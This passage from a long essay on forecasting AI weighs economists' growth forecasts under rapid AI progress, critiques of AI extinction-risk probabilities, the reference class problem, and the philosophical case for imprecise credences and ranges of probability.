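But the long record is not evidence that the necessary AI will arrive. According to Davidson, the acceleration ended in the nineteenth century and will resume only if AI can replace workers, so projecting it forward assumes the arrival that the forecast is supposed to estimate. Karnofsky uses Roodman's model only to argue that the idea of explosive growth shouldn't face a heavy burden of proof, which the model can support. He concedes that recent growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

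In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson estimates at least a 10% chance that AI will drive growth of 30% a year this century. He gets this by multiplying a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a probability of more than one third that explosive growth follows. He also estimates at least a 25% chance that growth will slow markedly, so that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years.

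### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen to the American economy at different speeds of AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, then forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario.

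In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

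Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They thought substantial AI progress was more likely than not, but their median forecast for economic growth was an ordinary 2.5% a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. The table gives median forecasts for later years.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Annual growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
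|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

Growth of 3.5% would be lower than the American average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. It would still make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. The economists expected the labour force to shrink from about 62% of adults to 55%, and AI to account for roughly ten million lost jobs.

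The medians hide a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual distributions for growth under rapid progress, the result was a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year in the late 2040s. They also found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from views about how soon it would exist.

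The sample is a reason for caution because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had recruited for being well known. The survey closed nine months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so the 14% forecast for rapid progress may be out of date. The timing matters less for the conditional forecasts, because respondents were asked to assume rapid progress when making them.

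### AGI without a transformed economy

The economists' most common explanation for their modest forecasts was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. Davidson dates the electrification of Britain and the United States to between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Respondents also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, an ageing population, and trade wars.

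A few tasks that AI can't do could also hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research an economy could do with unlimited computing power, if AI could perform a share α of the tasks and human labour L did the others:

maximum research = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If no such substitution is possible, σ is 0, and automating half the tasks at most doubles research, while automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the limits are fourfold and a hundredfold. Partial automation therefore can't produce unlimited growth, but the limit is high once people do only a tenth of the tasks. An economy with finite computing power would stay below that limit.

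The opposing view is that AI won't spread like earlier technologies, because it can do some of the work needed to adopt it. MacAskill later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort will grow at close to the AI rate. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will take as long to spread as electricity did. It is a weaker argument about the whole economy, where new ideas still depend on factories, regulators and physical experiments.

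Sarma and colleagues distinguish between AI's technical capability, its deployment and the transformation of society. AGI requires only the first, but transformative AI in Cotra's sense requires all three. For someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, the probability of explosive growth depends heavily on how likely it is to follow:

- The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly one half if AI can broadly replace human labour. That gives 40% overall.
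- Davidson's lower limit of one third gives about 27%.
- The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues put about a tenth of their probability above 8.4% growth in the late 2040s, even with rapid AI progress. Growth of 30% a year must have a smaller share than that. If its chance is also below 10% for the whole century, the result is under 8%.

A low probability of transformative AI is compatible with a high probability of AGI. Someone who expects AGI by 2040 but thinks it would take another thirty years to change the economy should expect transformative AI around 2070, if at all.

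Slow diffusion also undermines a common reason for thinking AGI is far away: economic growth has not accelerated. The economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2020s was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if AI progress is rapid, with a typical range of 1.2% to 5.5% in the rapid case. Growth of 2.5% is well within that range, so it should barely lower anyone's credence that AI is advancing quickly.

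## The case that these forecasts are speculation

The economists who expect slow growth still put numbers on their forecasts, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object to the numbers themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They think governments should also ask for the evidence behind estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which people often quote in debates about regulation.

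They object to only some AI forecasting. They do not object to extinction estimates as academic work or as help for private companies, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on those.

### Three ways to justify a probability

They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by arguing from past cases, deducing the answer from a theory, or appealing to personal judgement.

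Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. Geopolitical events are harder to estimate this way. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, belonged to wider groups such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but they argue that extinction from AI is far less similar to past events than a Greek exit was. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these comparisons helps to estimate whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

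Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or governance. Some forecasters, such as Cotra, have tried to derive AGI's computing requirements from the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. Such models also don't address whether people would lose control of AGI, and no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

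Plentiful data don't always help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a statistical curve that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks until one attack kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism within fifty years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the curve bent slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

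The remaining basis for forecasts is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate of the risk from AI among AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among superforecasters, and the reasons participants gave resembled everyday speculation. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

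A survey that titotal describes supports this view. College graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 2% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers showed respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of these answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The result shows that some estimates have little to do with AI, though the respondents were members of the public, so it is weaker evidence about people who have studied the subject for years.

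Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the errors mostly make the risk look too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because governments face pressure to restrict AI based on high estimates, so the people who give those estimates must defend them.

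### What a government owes the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speculative forecasts can't legitimately justify restricting people's freedom. In a liberal democracy, they say, a government must be able to explain such restrictions, and it can't do so if its forecasters can't explain their numbers. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. The ban would mainly harm the people and companies who benefit from open models, and they could reasonably reject a speculative estimate as the reason for it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

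This principle also covers restrictions justified in words, so a minister who calls AI "extremely dangerous" owes the public the same explanation as one who puts the risk at 10%. The principle treats freedom to develop AI as the default. People who would suffer in a catastrophe could complain, on similar grounds, that developers are exposing them to a risk because of a disputed belief that it is small. Liberal governments do usually treat freedom as the default, so Narayanan and Kapoor's position is reasonable, but it depends on that political premise as well as on the unreliability of the estimates.

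### The reference class problem

The difficulty of choosing which past cases to count is much older than AI forecasting. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons can be grouped with sixty-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners, and these groups have different death rates. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for the frequency interpretation of probability, and often as a fatal one. Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem also arise in the classical, logical, propensity and subjective accounts.

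Degrees of belief face the reference class problem if a rational person's credence should follow the known frequencies, because the person has to choose which frequencies to follow. A Bayesian who requires only coherence avoids this problem, but coherence permits any credence in the smoker's death from 1% to 99%, so it gives no reason to trust one figure over another. In Hájek's view, accounts that avoid the problem also fail to explain why probability should guide decisions.

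Doctors and insurers also face the reference class problem, so it can't by itself single out AI forecasts. But the choice of reference class affects some estimates more than others. An insurer's estimate might change by 20%. In Davidson's calendar-year calculation, repeated for the end of 2026, the probability of AGI by 2036 runs from 0.9% to 5.6% across his preferred range of starting points, a factor of about six. This range is wide but still excludes some answers. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters don't agree on any set of cases to start from.

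Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that the problem is easier for someone making many predictions at once, because statistical methods can then reduce it efficiently. This helps with forecasts of AI milestones, which are numerous enough for forecasters to learn which comparisons work. But these methods can't settle the probability of any single case, such as the first arrival of AGI.

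### Can anyone measure skill at rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record, which forecasters might cite when they can't explain their estimates, couldn't show whether they exaggerate very small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one in a million event a 1% chance. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about 10⁸ forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about 10¹² under the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

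The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from luck, because one may get easier questions or fewer surprises. If they answer the same questions, this luck affects both equally and cancels out, so the comparison depends on the difference between their penalties on each question.

Take a question whose true probability p is below G's minimum, ε = 0.01. With natural logarithms, G's penalty minus F's is

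ln(p/ε) if the event happens

ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)] ≈ ε − p if it does not

The first difference is negative, because G gave the event a higher probability and so does better when it happens. Weighting each by its probability gives F's expected advantage:

p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

When p is spread evenly between 0 and ε, the first term averages −ε/4 and the rest averages ε/2, so F's mean advantage is ε/4, or 0.0025 per question. The variance comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen, and it is the average of p[ln(p/ε)]², which is also ε/4.

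F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so the number of questions needed is

N ≈ 1.645² × variance / mean² = 2.7 × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

If the questions cover all probabilities, only one in a hundred falls below 1%, so it takes about 110,000 questions. The same method works for the Brier score, where the mean advantage is ε²/3 and the variance is about ε³/3.

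| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities under 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

In the bottom row, a thousand questions have an average true probability of 0.5%, so about five of the events happen. F's forecasts add up to five expected events and G's to ten, so comparing these totals with the outcomes will usually show that G's forecasts are too high.

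A team could write a thousand questions about rare events such as coups, earthquakes and bank failures, though that is a lot. The events would also have to be fairly independent, since one financial crisis could cause many bank failures at once. The number of questions needed rises in inverse proportion to the probability, so detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 110,000 questions whose true probabilities are lower than that.

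The more serious difficulty is that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, the election record would be no reason to believe it. Likewise, a forecaster could be accurate about a thousand coups and earthquakes and still exaggerate the risk from AI, and more questions of that kind wouldn't reveal the error. Some researchers reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which avoids waiting for the outcome and has worked for questions about Covid-19 policies. But on questions about extinction, forecasters could do well by staying close to the published medians.

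Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster should report the upper end of their range. In a footnote, they more accurately give the mean as the best report. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That is close to the upper end, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability that this person's beliefs imply.

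Little of this affects forecasts of AI milestones, which usually involve probabilities well above 1%. If the true probabilities are 60%, a forecaster who says 60% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 30% after only about 28 questions that both answer.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a much broader objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The physicist David Deutsch, who has developed Popper's ideas, calls attempts to anticipate future knowledge prophecy rather than prediction.

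Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and ruled out only predictions of historical developments that depend on new knowledge. The arrival of AGI seems to be such a development, since nobody yet knows how to build it.

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, applies the argument to AI in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. The researcher Max Daniel had told him that forecasting AI is harder than forecasting the climate but is the same kind of problem. Masrani replies that climate scientists rely on physical laws, whereas AI forecasters rely on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in mid-2061. Trends stop, so nobody should expect a child who is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two to be fifty feet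 tall at fifty.

The distinction is sound, but it is less clean than Masrani suggests. A climate forecast for 2100 also depends on emissions, which depend on energy technologies nobody has invented yet. A forecaster can also give some probability to a trend ending. Cotra, for example, assumed the price of computing would level off.

Popper's argument is stronger against predicting the content of a discovery than against predicting how often discoveries happen. Someone who could describe a discovery in full would already have made it, but Davidson could estimate from past records that about one in 170 notable open conjectures is solved each year without knowing what the proofs would be. People have been able to describe AGI for decades, so the objection doesn't apply in the version which holds that a person in the year 1200 couldn't have given the internet a low probability because they couldn't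 have formed the idea of it.

The objection does count against precise dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, partly depend on coding uplift continuing to double, which no law guarantees. A forecast built on such a trend should leave substantial probability for much later dates, as Lifland's did.

### Numbers without data

Masrani also objects that people treat invented probabilities as if they were measurements. In 2020 Masrani criticised an example by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which $10,000 spent on AI safety saves an expected 100,000 future lives, while the same sum given to a malaria charity saves about three. The malaria figure comes from careful measurement, but the AI figure comes from assuming that there will be 10¹⁵ future people and that spending $1 billion would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.001%. Putting both figures into the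 same formula hides this difference.

Masrani makes a similar objection to an arrival forecast in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the next century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and that he puts the chance at 0.00001%. A third imagined expert gives a figure more than a thousand times Ord's, which is too high to be a probability. Masrani argues that anyone can defend any number this way, and that listeners learn nothing because nobody has offered an argument to criticise.

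He isn't defending the frequency reading, and his own research is in Bayesian statistics. He and his podcast co-host, Ben Chugg, say the same in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024). He argues that a probability only measures someone's confidence unless real or simulated data constrain it.

That is a fair standard, and arrival forecasts now meet part of it. Forecasters have counts of past technologies, prices of computing power and measurements of what AI systems can do. Someone who says 0.00001% has to explain why those measurements were almost as likely if AGI is centuries away as if it is near. Turning the data into a probability still takes judgement, as the disagreements over METR's report showed, but the data give critics something specific to dispute. Estimates of extinction risk rest on much less data, because nobody has observed how often people lose control of a superintelligent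 system.

### The charge of faith

In 2012 the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues compared belief in the singularity to belief in miracles. By the singularity they meant the arrival of machines that exceed human intelligence, much as Good had imagined. They noted that such an event is momentous, unseen and distant in time, like the miracles of Christianity. They concluded that believers could neither deduce it from premises that are certain nor support it with evidence. On this view believers are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith. The three left open whether the singularity would happen.

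The case against the deductive argument is that its first premise, that AI will eventually reach human level, isn't certain. Human minds might process information in ways that no standard computer can, in which case AI running on such computers would never match them.

A Bayesian can accept this completely, because a premise that isn't certain can still have a probability of 90%. Davidson's central estimate includes a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity, replied that pure deduction is little use outside mathematics. He thought people planning for new technology should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

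The complaint about evidence was stronger in 2012 than it is now. Bringsjord and his colleagues suggested a test in which a computer would write a program from a description of a simple function in mathematical notation. AI systems can now often complete software tasks that take a human expert several hours. This gives believers evidence to cite, though it doesn't show that machines will exceed human intelligence in general.

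The AI Futures forecasters' method requires them to discard the scenarios with the fastest progress if the predicted dates pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher. "Faith" is therefore a poor description of their forecasts, though it would still fit someone whose credence no result could lower.

### Do words avoid the problem?

The main reply to these critics is that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same guesses in words. Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, imagines a team of experts who study whether people can reach Mars by 2050 and report that it is "unlikely". That could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might make quite different plans for each. The team could invent more precise phrases, but everyone would have to learn what each one meant, and percentages already express these distinctions.

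Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, made the same point in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She cited a study in which 23 NATO officers differed widely in how they interpreted common expressions of probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. But they could see this difference only because Khan gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, they might have assumed she agreed with them.

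They also make forecasts of their own, in words rather than numbers. In 2024 they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society, but readers can't tell whether a transformation in 2045 would count against that forecast.

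Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander's essay, which came out before theirs. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but object that the available estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Alexander's arguments therefore apply more to Masrani and Chugg, who reject such probabilities in principle.

### Numbers that people can check

Numerical forecasts are also easier to check against events. Hickman's example is a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, commentators wrote that Russia probably wouldn't invade, or that it wouldn't. The Brier penalty is 0.44 for the first Metaculus forecast and 0.09 for the last. One event proves little about skill, but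 anyone can add these penalties to those from other questions.

Alexander makes a similar argument about Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, a company does better in the long run by using their figure than by picking another. He thinks it would be odd to deny that such a number is a probability. This is a good argument about elections and impeachments, where the team has a record, but it doesn't show that the team's estimate of extinction is as useful.

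People can also check numbers against each other before anything happens. Hickman describes someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. After the attack happens, this person raises the risk to one in a thousand. Bayes' theorem doesn't allow that:

P(extinction | attack) ≤ P(extinction) / P(attack) = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

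A person who moves to one in a thousand must have started with inconsistent beliefs. Hickman seems not to have noticed this, but the slip supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the example had used "very unlikely" and "rather more worried" instead of numbers.

### How much a probability reveals about knowledge

Many people feel that giving a precise probability implies more knowledge about AI than anyone has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows. He sees nothing wrong with assigning a 50% chance of heads to both a fair coin and an unfamiliar one, the example Halpern had used to argue against single probabilities. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

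He goes further and says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. Almost everyone objects to that figure, so he concludes that they must know something relevant, such as how rarely technologies destroy the world.

The second part of this is right, but the 50% rule fails for dates. If someone who knows nothing gives 50% to AGI by 2040 and also 50% to AGI by 2060, they give zero probability to its arrival between those years. To avoid this, they have to choose how to divide up the future, and different divisions give different answers. People who start from ignorance therefore face the reference class problem too.

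Ignorance can lead people to overestimate rare events. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Someone who knows little about a subject can still have good reason to think an event extremely unlikely.

### Deciding without an estimate

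A government that declines to give a probability must still decide whether to take precautions. If it weighs only expected costs and rejects a precaution worth taking at any probability above 5%, it is acting as if the probability is 5% or lower.

Alexander illustrates this with a President who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The President has no model of such events, but would probably alert the military and wouldn't alert banana plantations. Alexander thinks this implies that the President judges the aliens more likely to attack than to want bananas. Masrani denies this and says the President thinks of possible actions, criticises each one and chooses whichever survives the criticism. Alerting the plantations fails because it would achieve nothing.

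But saying that it would achieve nothing is already a judgement about what the aliens are likely to do. Masrani is right that the President needs no exact figure, and in the 5% example too, the government only has to decide which side of the line the risk is on. But the government can't avoid that kind of judgement, as Alexander rightly says. Masrani also concludes by his own method that people should spend time and money on the risks of AI, because his earlier decision to do nothing didn't survive criticism. So someone can reject these probabilities and still take the danger seriously.

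Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this. A government may reject a restriction that it can't justify publicly, even if the expected benefit is positive. They also worry that when the possible loss is enormous, its size settles the decision and the estimated probability hardly matters. If a catastrophe would do a billion times as much harm as the precaution, the threshold for acting falls from 5% to one in a billion, and no forecaster could show that the risk from AI is below that. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

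### Which forecasts the objections affect

| Objection | Arrival of AGI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| No reference class | Widens the range of estimates | Leaves no agreed starting point |
| No reliable theory | Applies, though forecasters can test some inputs | Applies fully |
| Nobody can measure skill | Mostly fails, because nearer milestones resolve | Applies, mainly because skill may not carry over |
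| Governments must explain restrictions | Applies if a restriction depends on an arrival date | Applies |
| Nobody can predict new knowledge | Counts against precise dates | Applies through arrival, and to future safety methods |
| Credences need data | Forecasts partly meet the standard | Estimates mostly fail it |
| Belief rests on faith | Weaker than in 2012 | Not its target |

Better forecasts of arrival can't make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. If arrival has a probability of 60%, and extinction given arrival could have a probability anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the combined probability ranges from 0.006% to 6%. If the arrival estimate were halved or raised to 100%, the top of the range would still be a thousand times the bottom.

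Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the forecasters on the arrival of advanced AI than their title suggests. They discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority if they agreed with this forecast. They accept the 96% for the question as Metaculus defined it, by performance on graduate exams, but deny that passing those exams amounts to AGI.

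## The case for ranges of probability

People can distrust exact forecasts of AGI without thinking that every forecast is equally good. After the recent progress of AI systems, a one in a million chance of AGI by 2040 is hard to defend, and so is a 99.99% chance while experts still disagree about what remains to be solved. But little in the evidence favours 30% over 35%. Hájek and Strasser took roughly this view, suggesting that the evidence may not justify any precise probability. Philosophers who agree represent a person's belief by a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence.

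### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. In his terms, people face risk when they can calculate the probabilities, as with dice, or get them from long records, as with house fires. They face uncertainty when they can do neither, as when an entrepreneur launches a new kind of product. John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that some probabilities cannot be given a number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

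In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a test of whether people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble at random, and a winning bet pays £1.

| Bet | Winning marbles |
|---|---|
| Red | 30 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 |

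Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice implies r > b. The second implies b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r.

Ranges can explain both preferences. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while blue could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning prefers red to blue (1/3 against 0) and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3).

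The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments have found this pattern is rarer than people usually assume. Another explanation is that people suspect anyone offering a bet has an advantage over them. So Ellsberg's urn shows that ranges can make sense of a common preference, but the preference could still be a mistake.

### A committee of forecasters

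Formally, an imprecise credence is a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every claim. Philosophers compare the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The set represents the beliefs of one person, who holds only the views that all the members share. If some members give AGI by 2040 a probability above one half and others give it a probability below one half, the person has no view on whether it is more likely than not.

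A range from 5% to 77% is different from a credence of 50%. Suppose someone can choose between £100 if a fair coin lands heads and £100 if AGI arrives by 2040. A person with a credence of 50% in AGI by 2040 is indifferent, so adding £1 to the coin prize would lead them to choose the coin. For a person with the range, the AGI bet is worth anything from £5 to £77, and the extra £1 doesn't help them choose. Ranges can therefore express the difference Halpern saw between a coin known to be fair and one about which nothing is known.

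Bayes' theorem applies to each prior in the range separately. Suppose the priors for AGI by 2040 run from 1% to 40%, and everyone agrees that a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5. The lowest odds rise from 1/99 to 5/99, or about 5%. The highest odds rise from 2/3 to 10/3, or about 77%. The table continues the example with further evidence of the same strength, assuming each piece is new information given the others.

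| Pieces of evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 40% | 39 |
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 77% | 72 |
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 94% | 74 |
| 3 | 125 | 56% | 99% | 43 |
| 4 | 625 | 86% | 99.8% | 13 |

The first piece of evidence nearly doubles the width of the range, although it moves every member's probability in the same direction. The highest odds remain 66 times the lowest throughout. The range narrows in percentage points only once most members' probabilities approach certainty. After three pieces of evidence, every member's probability of AGI by 2040 is above 50%, so the person also considers it more likely than not.

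Members may also disagree about the evidence itself. In the earlier example based on METR's report, allowing for a mistaken report cut the likelihood ratio from 10 to about 3. If the committee includes both values, the range after the first piece of evidence is 3% to 87%.

### When evidence can't narrow the range

A range that starts at "anything above 0% and below 100%" never changes, a phenomenon philosophers call belief inertia. For every posterior probability in the range, some prior in the range leads to it. With a likelihood ratio of 5, for example, a prior of about 17% becomes 50%, and other priors produce every other value in the range.

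Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. This is excellent evidence that the coin is close to fair. Yet if the committee includes every possible opinion about the bias, its range for heads on the next flip still spans everything between 0% and 100%. Excluding extreme starting predictions doesn't solve the problem, because some of the remaining members barely respond to the evidence. A member who starts as if they had already seen 900,000 heads in a million flips still gives heads about a 90% chance after the 1,000 real flips.

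Limiting stubbornness works in this case. If each member's prior counts for only ten imaginary flips, like the imaginary trials in Davidson's method, the range after 1,000 real flips is 49.5% to 50.5%. But someone has to choose the limit. Vallinder's main argument is that people who include every prior compatible with the evidence, as strict defenders of ranges recommend, must start with the widest possible range for almost every claim. They can avoid this only by using judgement to exclude some priors, which is what the strict defenders criticised other Bayesians for doing. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

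The 1% and 40% in the AGI example have this problem. If the committee adds a member who starts at 0.1%, the lower end of the range after the first piece of evidence is 0.5% instead of 5%. With a range, nobody has to choose arbitrarily between 30% and 35%, but somebody still has to justify the exact numbers at its ends.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to ranges is about decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who cares only about money and hears in advance that they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. With AGI by 2040 as the claim, the bets are:

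- **Bet A:** lose $10 if AGI arrives by 2040, win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if AGI arrives by 2040, lose $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish. A person with a single credence p never refuses both, because at least one bet always has a positive expected value. Bet A's expected value is 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 60%, and Bet B's is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 40%.

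For someone with a range of 5% to 77%, Bet A is worth between −$4.25 and $13.75, and Bet B between −$8.75 and $9.25. If they are free to accept or refuse each bet, as seems natural, then they are free to refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise credences.

Elga also rejects several repairs to the view. One is to bet as if one's credence were the midpoint of the range, 41%, but a person who objects to exact credences has as much reason to object to exact betting odds. Another is to say that refusing Bet A commits a person to accepting Bet B. He replies that Bet B's possible gains and losses are the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat Bet B differently because of the earlier offer.

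Several philosophers have defended ranges against this argument, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. One reply uses the worst-case rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range. A person who follows this rule can work out what they will do later. If they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a worst case of −$4.25. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, because its worst case alone is −$8.75. Their first decision is therefore between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets.

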